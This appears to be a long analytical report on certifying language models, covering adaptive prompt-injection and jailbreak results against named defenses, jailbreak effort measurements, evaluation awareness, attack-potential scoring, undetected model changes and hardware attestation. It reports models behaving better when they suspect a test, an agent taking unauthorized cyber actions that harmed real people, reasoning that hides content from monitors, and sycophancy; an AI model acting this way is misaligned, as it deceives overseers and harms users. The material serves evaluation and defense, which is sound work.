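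If 20 vendors each submitted a model that fails in 0.06% of sessions, that 5% chance means that on average one of them would get a clean result by luck. A single vendor could get the same advantage by testing 20 configurations and submitting the best result.

The attempts also have to be independent. An assessor who runs 50 attacks 100 times each has 5,000 results but has tested only 50 attacks. If each attack either always works or never works, and none worked in the test, the upper bound on the share of attacks that work is about 6%, roughly a hundred times higher than it would be for 5,000 independent attempts.

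A more serious problem, even with 5,000 unrelated attacks, is that the calculation assumes real sessions resemble the tests. That is reasonable for accidental errors, such as misreading a date, but attackers choose their inputs. Someone who finds the one wording in a million that works will use it every time, and may share it. The failure rate under attack therefore depends on how well attackers search as well as on the model.

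### Results under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defense. The developers of most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

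| Kind of defense | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| A separate detector that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, above 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| A check that relies on a secret | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, bypassed in every case |

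MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents that use tools. The adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also looked strong when Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against them, with attack success rates as low as 1%.

Hiding the defense's design from the attacker also gave some protection, but not much. Against MELON, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

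The team also ran a public online competition with more than 500 participants. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 123 against the strictest detector setting and 69 against MELON. On a selected set of scenarios, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

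The 100% is a collective result. A scenario counted as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it, so the figure is not the chance that a typical attacker succeeds. It is relevant to a public chatbot, which also faces a crowd, but too pessimistic for an internal tool that outsiders can barely reach.

The automated results also come from conditions that favored the attackers. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking detectors could see the detectors' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not. A success rate above 90% is therefore a poor estimate of how often everyday attacks succeed. The defenses can't be ranked by these rates, because the team tested them on different benchmarks.

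The results are much stronger evidence about testing. A near-zero score on a fixed set of attacks was almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On this view, a test that finds no successful attack is only as convincing as the effort behind it, so an assessor who attests to resistance has to show how hard the testers tried.

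Assessors also need to check the scoring, because they often use another model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and attacks can fool that model too. Nasr and colleagues verified all their successful attacks by hand, which is slow but removes one source of false results.

### What the 2026 tests found

Newer models have done better but are still not secure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, including Argon itself. Argon was also the most robust of the models attacked, but attacks on it still succeeded 13% of the time within 150 queries and 34% with the full budget. A certificate that gave only the 13% figure would be accurate but misleading. A buyer also needs the query limit, or preferably a curve showing how the success rate rises with the budget.

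The researchers had trouble comparing their results with earlier work because other teams' attacks were hard to reproduce, but they compared two attacks on 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used. A publicly available attack broke 2 scenarios, while the researchers' own attack broke 6 with a budget of just 25 queries. An assessor using the weaker attack would have reported a failure rate of 2.5% instead of 7.5%. Certifiers that keep their attacks private could easily disagree by this much without knowing why.

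Test results can also depend on the choice of benchmark. *PIArena* (2026) tested defenses across many datasets and found that those effective on one benchmark often failed on others.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defense configurations with more than 20,000 attacks from a system that learned from its failures. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Output filtering, in which the application's own code checks each response before the user sees it, held up, and none of the 15,000 attacks against it succeeded.

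The upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.02% if those attacks had been independent, but each round built on the last. Even so, a clean result against an attacker that was trying to improve is more impressive than one against a fixed list. The main limitation is that the test concerned secrets the researchers had planted. Code can check a response for a known secret much more easily than it can recognize a harmful email that the user might plausibly have wanted to send. An assessor could reasonably attest that an application with this filter protects specified secrets against the attacks tested. That claim is useful, but much narrower than saying the model resists prompt injection.

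Progent also works outside the model, applying policies that limit what an agent may do. Its developers attacked it themselves and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. The security group LaunchSafe Research set out to repeat the test on a weaker agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), its paper, points out that an attack can succeed only if the agent is able to carry out the attacker's task. An incompetent agent may therefore look secure, and attacks could succeed more often when the vendor gives it a better model. Assessors can check for this by running the same attacks with the defense switched off, as LaunchSafe did.

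Adaptive tests also take a lot of resources to run, which keeps the samples small. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests a new defense on 420 cases for fixed attacks but only 40 for adaptive ones. Even if no attack succeeded in 40 independent cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would be about 7%. Buyers therefore tend to get the least precise estimates from the tests that are most informative about an attacker.

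### How much effort a break takes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records how long its experts need to break a model's safeguards, which they have always managed to do so far. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists vulnerabilities in every system tested, but also a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes for the earlier model to 7 hours for the later one.

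This is real progress, but only for certain kinds of request. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Buyers therefore can't assume that a smarter model is harder to manipulate, or that strong protection in one area extends to another.

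More recent tests found similar weaknesses. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a GPT-5.5 jailbreak, which they automated with Codex, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. A certifier that relied on those tests would have been vouching for a version that the testers hadn't attacked.

GPT-5.6 had the same problem. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that, according to OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks, single methods that work across many kinds of malicious request, in every round of testing before launch. The institute developed some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

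The six-hour figure depends on who was testing and what they knew. When the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so the testers could examine the others separately. An outsider without this help might need much longer. But the institute has a small team, and a popular model has many thousands of potential attackers.

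### Models that recognize a test

These tests all rely on a model behaving the same way under test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, can change how it behaves. For example, a model might refuse an instruction in an email it recognizes as staged, but follow the same instruction in a real inbox.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states to look for cases in which the model treated a situation as a test and let that affect a choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), this happened in more than two-fifths of the audit transcripts, up from about a third for three earlier models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered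 in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. UK AISI's measure is broader, because a model can consider that possibility without acting on it.

An assessor needs to know how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested, and cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of this. A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. The experiment measured cheating, but the same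 method could be used to measure resistance to attackers.

If a model suspected a test in nine out of ten trials but never in real use, and behaved perfectly whenever it did, only 500 of the 5,000 clean trials would be evidence of how it treats real users. The upper bound on its failure rate would rise from 0.06% to 0.6%, or up to 6,000 failures in a million sessions. If it suspected a test in every trial, the trials would provide no evidence of how it treats real users. This is a worst case, since many models that suspect a test probably behave much as they would anyway. But a certifier that hasn't measured the effect can't rule out the worst case.

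A model that suspects its situation is simulated doesn't always behave better. In a UK AISI cyber test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

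Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. A failed test still counts against the model, but a pass is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. The meaning of a certificate would depend heavily on which explanation is correct.

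Assessors can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. A model may therefore suspect that it is being tested even if its written reasoning doesn't mention a test.

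A better approach is to vary the conditions, as peralice did. An assessor could run the same attacks in obviously artificial sessions and in close copies of real ones, then report how much the model's behavior differed. A large difference would be a reason to refuse the certificate. A small one would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the model might have recognized the realistic sessions as tests too.

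### How Common Criteria rates attackers

Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether an attacker could break each defense, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defense that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way that good cryptography is. That standard is sensible for researchers, but if every model fails it, it can't help a buyer choose between a model that takes 10 minutes to break and one that takes 7 hours.

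Common Criteria, a security certification scheme for IT products whose certificates many countries recognize, does measure difficulty. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* explains that the party seeking certification first writes a "security target" listing the security requirements it claims the product meets. Evaluators then check the product against that document using a shared methodology, which sets the minimum they have to do, according to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024).

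When evaluators look for weaknesses, they give each possible attack a score for its "attack potential", which is roughly the effort it requires. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2017) adds up points for five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and use the weakness | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
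| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Secrets known to a few individuals: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | A month or more, or at least 100 samples: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-made equipment: 9 |

The easiest successful attack determines the rating. If any attack worth fewer than 10 points succeeds, the product gets no rating. To be rated as resistant to attackers with "high" potential, it must withstand every attack worth fewer than 25 points. The certificate doesn't cover harder attacks, which may still succeed.

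The methodology gives the example of a terminal protected by a passcode of at least four digits. An attacker can make 60 guesses an hour, so guessing a four-digit code takes about 42 hours on average. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. The attack scores 1 point for time and none for the other factors, and the terminal gets no rating.

Language models would do little better on this table. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak would score 6 points for expertise and none for time, because it took six hours. If the testers had unlimited access and standard equipment, the total would be between 6 and 13, depending on how much confidential information they used. GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, as first tested, would get either no rating or the lowest one.

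The table is also too coarse to show the 40-fold improvement that the UK institute measured. Both 10 minutes and 7 hours are less than a day, so each scores zero for time.

The Common Criteria methodology states that its point values have no mathematical proof and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Smartcards have their own version, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A version for language models would need to measure time in hours, and probably count queries and computing costs as well. Someone would have to set the point values using records of real attacks, which the UK institute is well placed to supply.

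### A claim that states the attacker's effort

A vendor doesn't need to wait for the points table to use the underlying idea. It could claim that its agent resists attackers up to a stated level of effort:

> Version 3.1 of the agent, with its standard classifiers on, resists an attacker who has expert skill, public information, ordinary customer access, commercially available tools, $1,000 of computing and 40 hours. "Resists" means that no method this attacker finds makes the agent follow a harmful hidden instruction in more than 2% of coding sessions the attacker has not seen. The claim expires after 90 days, or earlier if the vendor changes the model or its classifiers.

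The numbers are invented, but an assessor could sign a claim like this despite the evidence that experts eventually break everything, because it doesn't promise that the agent is unbreakable. Anyone can disprove it by demonstrating a method that took less effort. The requirement for unseen sessions also addresses Anthropic's objection to Gray Swan's stronger attacker, which trained on the same scenarios used to score it.

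Buyers could match the claim to what they need to protect. Forty hours of an expert's time might cost several thousand dollars. That cost could deter someone from stealing a list of meeting times, but not from attacking an agent that can move millions of dollars.

Testing the claim properly would be expensive. Suppose ten experts each spend 40 hours trying to manipulate the agent and all fail. Applying the zero-failure calculation to experts instead of trials gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar experts who might still succeed. Bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 experts and 2,360 hours of work. Public competitions are a cheaper way to recruit attackers, but organizers can't easily tell how skilled the participants are or how hard they tried.

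The effort needed to jailbreak a model also won't stay fixed. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software can do what once took an expert many hours, a claim about how many expert hours a model can withstand may become false even though the model hasn't changed. Better attacking models have the same effect, because they give laypeople something close to expertise. A certificate would have to specify which tools and models the assumed attacker can use, and assessors would have to repeat the tests when better ones appear.

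Another difficulty is that once somebody publishes a successful attack method, others can copy it in minutes. The Common Criteria methodology accounts for freely available tools reducing the expertise an attacker needs. A model certificate could similarly lapse whenever a working method becomes public. The methodology also warns that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may together make a product easier to break than their separate ratings suggest.

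The scale does not account for evaluation awareness. Its five factors describe the attacker, and using them assumes that the product responds to an evaluator as it would to anyone else. That assumption is safe for most smartcards but not for Mythos 5.2. An assessor using the scale for a language model would also have to measure how often the model suspected a test and how much more often the same attacks worked when it didn't.

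## Whether a certificate still describes the model being served

If a vendor changes something the day after an assessor's test, the certificate may describe a system that no customer uses. At least seven things can change, and the company that holds the certificate controls only some of them.

| What changes | Who can change it | How the change could make a certificate misleading |
|---|---|---|
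| Weights | The model's developer | New training makes the model more eager to please |
| System prompt | The developer, the vendor, or one employee with access | A new line tells the agent to follow requests it finds in documents |
| Filters and fallback models | The developer or the vendor | A loosened classifier lets through requests it used to block |
| Tools | The vendor or the customer | Access to email gives attackers a new place to hide instructions |
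| Numerical precision | The company that hosts the model | The host rounds the weights to save memory, which alters some answers |
| Conversation length | The user | Safeguards that worked in short exchanges weaken after many messages |
| Fine-tuning | The customer | Training on the customer's own data weakens the model's refusals |

### Updates, edits and bugs

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail a change to the weights that went wrong. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday, April 27. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

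ChatGPT users had three configurations in less than a week: the new weights, the new weights with an edited prompt, and then the old weights again. A certifier that retested on one random day each quarter would have had about a 5% chance of testing the faulty version.

More frequent testing might not have helped either, because a certifier that reran OpenAI's own pre-release tests would have renewed the certificate. The results of those tests looked good, and so did those of a small user trial. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

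OpenAI initially attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the training signal that kept it in check. One of them rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings. The company didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. A certifier that relied on announcements therefore wouldn't have known to retest. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a release.

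Changing a system prompt takes even less work, and the company's managers may not know it has happened. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. People at Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor could have checked who could edit the prompt and whether anyone else had to approve the edits, whereas more adversarial testing of the model before release would not have prevented the incidents.

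A configuration can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. During those weeks, Anthropic could have told a certifier in good faith that nothing had changed.

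### Long conversations and customers' own training

Sometimes the vendor changes nothing, but customers use the model in a way that the assessor didn't test. OpenAI's statement *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

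The statement doesn't give a failure rate or the number of messages at which the problem begins. A certificate would need both, because a test of single requests provides almost no evidence about how the model behaves at the hundredth message.

OpenAI has since reported that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of suicide-related responses meeting its standards from 77% to 91%, and it put reliability in longer, more difficult conversations above 95%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that the update reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in recent real use. When OpenAI tested giving the later GPT-5.5 Instant summaries of earlier safety-related context, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

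These are the company's own figures, but they illustrate a drawback of strict certification. If every update ends a certificate, a vendor whose model has a dangerous weakness can keep its certificate only by leaving the weakness unfixed.

Fine-tuning is harder for a certifier to track because each customer does it separately. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues whose title states that fine-tuning compromises the safety of aligned models "even when users do not intend to".

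Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on subjects outside the training data. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained a small Llama model on programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. Their statistical test could detect a difference from the original model more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Such a difference doesn't necessarily make the model less safe. But a customer who trains a model on insurance claims can't assume that its behavior on everything else is unchanged since certification, and a certificate for the original model shouldn't cover the customer's version until somebody tests it.

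### Which changes require a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". In the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3*, which defines the Act's terms, this covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affect the system's compliance with the Act. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. The Commission's copy of *Recital 128*, from the Act's preamble, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

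Article 3 covers a change if compliance "is affected" as a result, while Recital 128 covers any change that "may affect" compliance. Under the narrower wording, a vendor could argue that an edit to a language model isn't a substantial modification until somebody shows that it did harm. But nobody can show that without testing the system again, which the vendor is trying to avoid. The recital's wording is more useful, although recitals only help to interpret a law and don't create duties by themselves.

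Recital 128 also makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release. Their automatic changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the initial assessment covered them. Vendors of models that don't keep learning could still use the words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3 to get ordinary updates approved in advance.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. Until the office settles the question, vendors have to decide for themselves whether a new system prompt counts as one.

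Providers usually decide for themselves whether they have passed, because under internal control the company that changed the system also reassesses it. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides what to do. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, and fine-tuning could count as a substantial modification.

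The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of advance approval for medical software. A law passed in 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its product. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of each change the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing those changes, including the results they must achieve.
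3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Under the ordinary rules, other changes generally require a new submission if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The FDA's approach has two advantages over the AI Act's. Someone outside the company reads the plan before the changes happen, and the ordinary rules apply to changes that *could* cause a problem, so the manufacturer can't wait for proof of harm before following them.

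A certifier could adapt this to language models. The plan might let a vendor reword its system prompt if the whole system then passes a fixed set of attacks, but end the certificate if the vendor adds a tool or replaces the model. Fixed attacks are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, but the vendor can run them after every edit, and they can catch accidental damage. The GPT-4o case suggests that the vendor should have to test all the changes in a release together, since testing each one separately missed the problem. It also suggests that the plan should include some open-ended testing by people and specify what happens when the testers have doubts that the scores don't support.

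### A system prompt edited after a week

Suppose a vendor gets a certificate for an agent that screens job applicants. Some applicants complain that the agent ignores notes in their documents, such as a request to use a different first name. A week after certification, an employee adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to follow reasonable requests in application documents. The weights, classifiers and tools haven't changed, but the agent is now more likely to obey an applicant who writes "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page.

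| Rule | Does the edit trigger a reassessment? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control, which covers hiring tools | Yes, if the edit was unplanned and affects compliance, which includes resistance to manipulation | The vendor, which also does the reassessment |
| EU AI Act, notified body, if this were a biometric system | The same test applies | The notified body, once the vendor reports the change |
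| FDA rules, if this were a medical device | No, if an authorized plan covers the edit and the tests succeed; otherwise yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer at first |
| AIUC-1 | The next quarterly test could find the weakness, up to 12 weeks later | AIUC |
| A claim that lapses when the vendor changes the model or its classifiers | No, because a system prompt is neither | Nobody |

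For a hiring agent sold in Europe, the edit is best classed as a substantial modification, because it weakens the resistance to manipulation that the AI Act requires. But the Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, and a system already on the market when they do will stay exempt until its design changes significantly. A one-line edit might not count as a significant design change, even if it has serious effects.

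The last row of the table describes the earlier sample claims for Fable 5.1 and for an invented agent. Both have this gap, so they would stay in force after the edit, and a buyer would have no reason to doubt them.

One way to close the gap is to include in the certificate a cryptographic hash of the system prompt, a short code computed from the text. If anyone changes a single character, the hash no longer matches and the certificate is suspended until somebody reviews the edit. This would catch harmless corrections too, and the vendor would have to leave routinely changing parts, such as today's date, out of the hash. But employees wouldn't have to recognize that an edit was risky, which is the step most likely to fail here. The certifier would still need a way to confirm that the prompt with the matching hash was the one in use.

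### How statistical tests detect a hidden change

None of these rules helps if the company conceals a change or doesn't know about it. An outsider can look for a change by comparing the answers customers get with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Checking for identical answers doesn't work, because language models usually give varying answers to the same question. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried removing the deliberate randomness, but across 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of two models.

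Gao and colleagues instead test whether two *sets* of answers could have come from the same source. Their test works like this:

1. The tester chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from the trusted copy and ten from the service, using the same settings.
3. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character.
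4. It calculates the average similarity within each set and between the two sets. If *s* is the average similarity, the distance is *s*(copy, copy) + *s*(service, service) − 2*s*(copy, service).
5. It shuffles all the answers into two random piles many times and recalculates the distance each time. If very few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

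For example, if answers from the same source match at 40% of positions on average and answers from different sources match at 30%, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If the service is running the same model, answers should match equally well within and between sources, so the distance should be close to zero.

In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as rounded weights or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that the team didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.

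### How often models change

Newer methods are cheap enough to run continuously. Some services return log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to the most likely next tokens. These scores give much more information than the answer alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and compare the average scores over time. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

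Researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about 58% of services would change at least once during the term of a one-year certificate. The rate varied between providers, from 2.2 changes a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

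The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and some of these changes were probably harmless. It also needs the provider to return log probabilities, and only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so. According to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic did not return them as of March 2025.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to detect changes to a model from its answers alone. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given input with the same token every time. But for certain inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model may give either one. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so a tester can check each day whether the answers to a few of these inputs still vary.

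Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 services. A public changelog directly confirmed only one of them. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for a Mistral model with about 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Anyone relying on a certificate for the smaller model would have been using the larger one.

A certifier could use these methods by recording reference answers on the day it tests the system, then checking the service against them every day. This would be especially valuable for Claude or GPT, because outsiders don't have the weights to make a trusted copy. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colors, because models differ in which options they choose most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less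 than five cents, so daily checks would cost under $20 a year.

The certifier would need a stricter threshold than researchers normally use, because a test with a 5% false alarm rate, run daily, would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Miao and colleagues also found that minor changes to the settings could make some models fail even with unchanged weights. This is less of a problem for a certifier than for someone who wants to know which model is running, because the certificate covers the settings too, and an alarm only has to prompt an investigation.

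### Providers that try to hide a change

These tests work much less well against a provider that tries to cheat. Cai and colleagues examined two simple ways to do so. A provider can send most requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper version. When only 20% of the answers came from a version with rounded weights, Gao and colleagues' test performed no better than chance. A provider can also recognize likely test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

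Ordinary benchmarks aren't a reliable substitute. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its rounded version scored 77.8%. A tester could easily mistake that difference for noise.

A certifier can make cheating harder by changing its questions and sending them from ordinary customer accounts. Providers can evade the tie-breaking method more easily because its inputs are short, odd strings that real customers rarely send.

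Resellers have the most obvious motive to cheat, since a cheaper model increases their profit on every request. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. The study identified 17 of these services used in 187 research papers and audited three of them. Of the 24 model connections checked, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers.

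Safety scores also shifted, with some resold models appearing less harmful than the official ones and others scoring nearly twice as high for harmfulness. A vendor that builds an agent on a resold model therefore can't rely on a certificate for the original. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a service that passes today may use a different model tomorrow.

### Tying a test result to specific weights

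Hardware attestation avoids the guesswork by having a chip record which model it ran. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to link a safety test to the model that customers later get:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
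2. The sealed area starts from published software. The chip signs a record of that software with a secret key built into the hardware, so that outsiders can check it.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. Neither can see the other's material.
4. The sealed area runs the test and computes hashes of the weights, code and questions. The chip signs a statement that ties these hashes to the result, and a public log stores it.
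5. When a customer later sends a question, another sealed area loads the model and checks its hash against the log. If the hashes don't match, it stops. If they do, the customer gets an answer with a signed record linking it to the audited model.

This prevents the developer from training on the auditor's questions, which it never sees, and from testing one model and selling another. Mixing in a cheaper model doesn't work either, because each answer comes with its own proof.

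The prototype ran a small Llama model on Amazon's servers without a graphics processor and produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an ordinary setup. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. Newer graphics processors have their own sealed areas, and Cai and colleagues found that using a sealed area reduced a similar model's output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the technology couldn't yet spread a model over several graphics processors, which the largest models need.

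To fit the small model into the sealed area, the team also had to round its weights. The rounded version gave toxic answers to about 12 of 500 prompts, compared with about 13 for the original. These counts are too small to show that rounding is harmless. If a developer audits the rounded version and sells the original, the log can prove that one came from the other, but customers have to assume that the two behave alike.

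The proof also depends on the chip being secure, so customers have to trust its maker. In the prototype, that was Amazon, which also ran the servers. Schnabl and colleagues cite several successful attacks on sealed areas, including one from 2025 that gave the processor false information about where data sat in its memory. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could sign a false record that looked real. The team suggests running the same audit on chips from different makers, so that a forger would have to break all of them. However, this would make the weights easier to steal, since a thief would need to break only one chip.

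A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip maker. The main problem is how long each proof takes to generate. In 2022, researchers needed 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system for language models, takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models. At three minutes each, a million proofs a day would require about 2,100 machines running around the clock.

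Random checks could reduce the number of answers a provider has to prove. Suppose a provider had to record every answer first, then prove that the certified model produced 300 of them that the certifier picked at random. A provider that used the wrong model for 1% of requests would have a 95% chance of getting caught. Like all such proofs, this requires the provider's cooperation, which a certifier could make a condition of the certificate.

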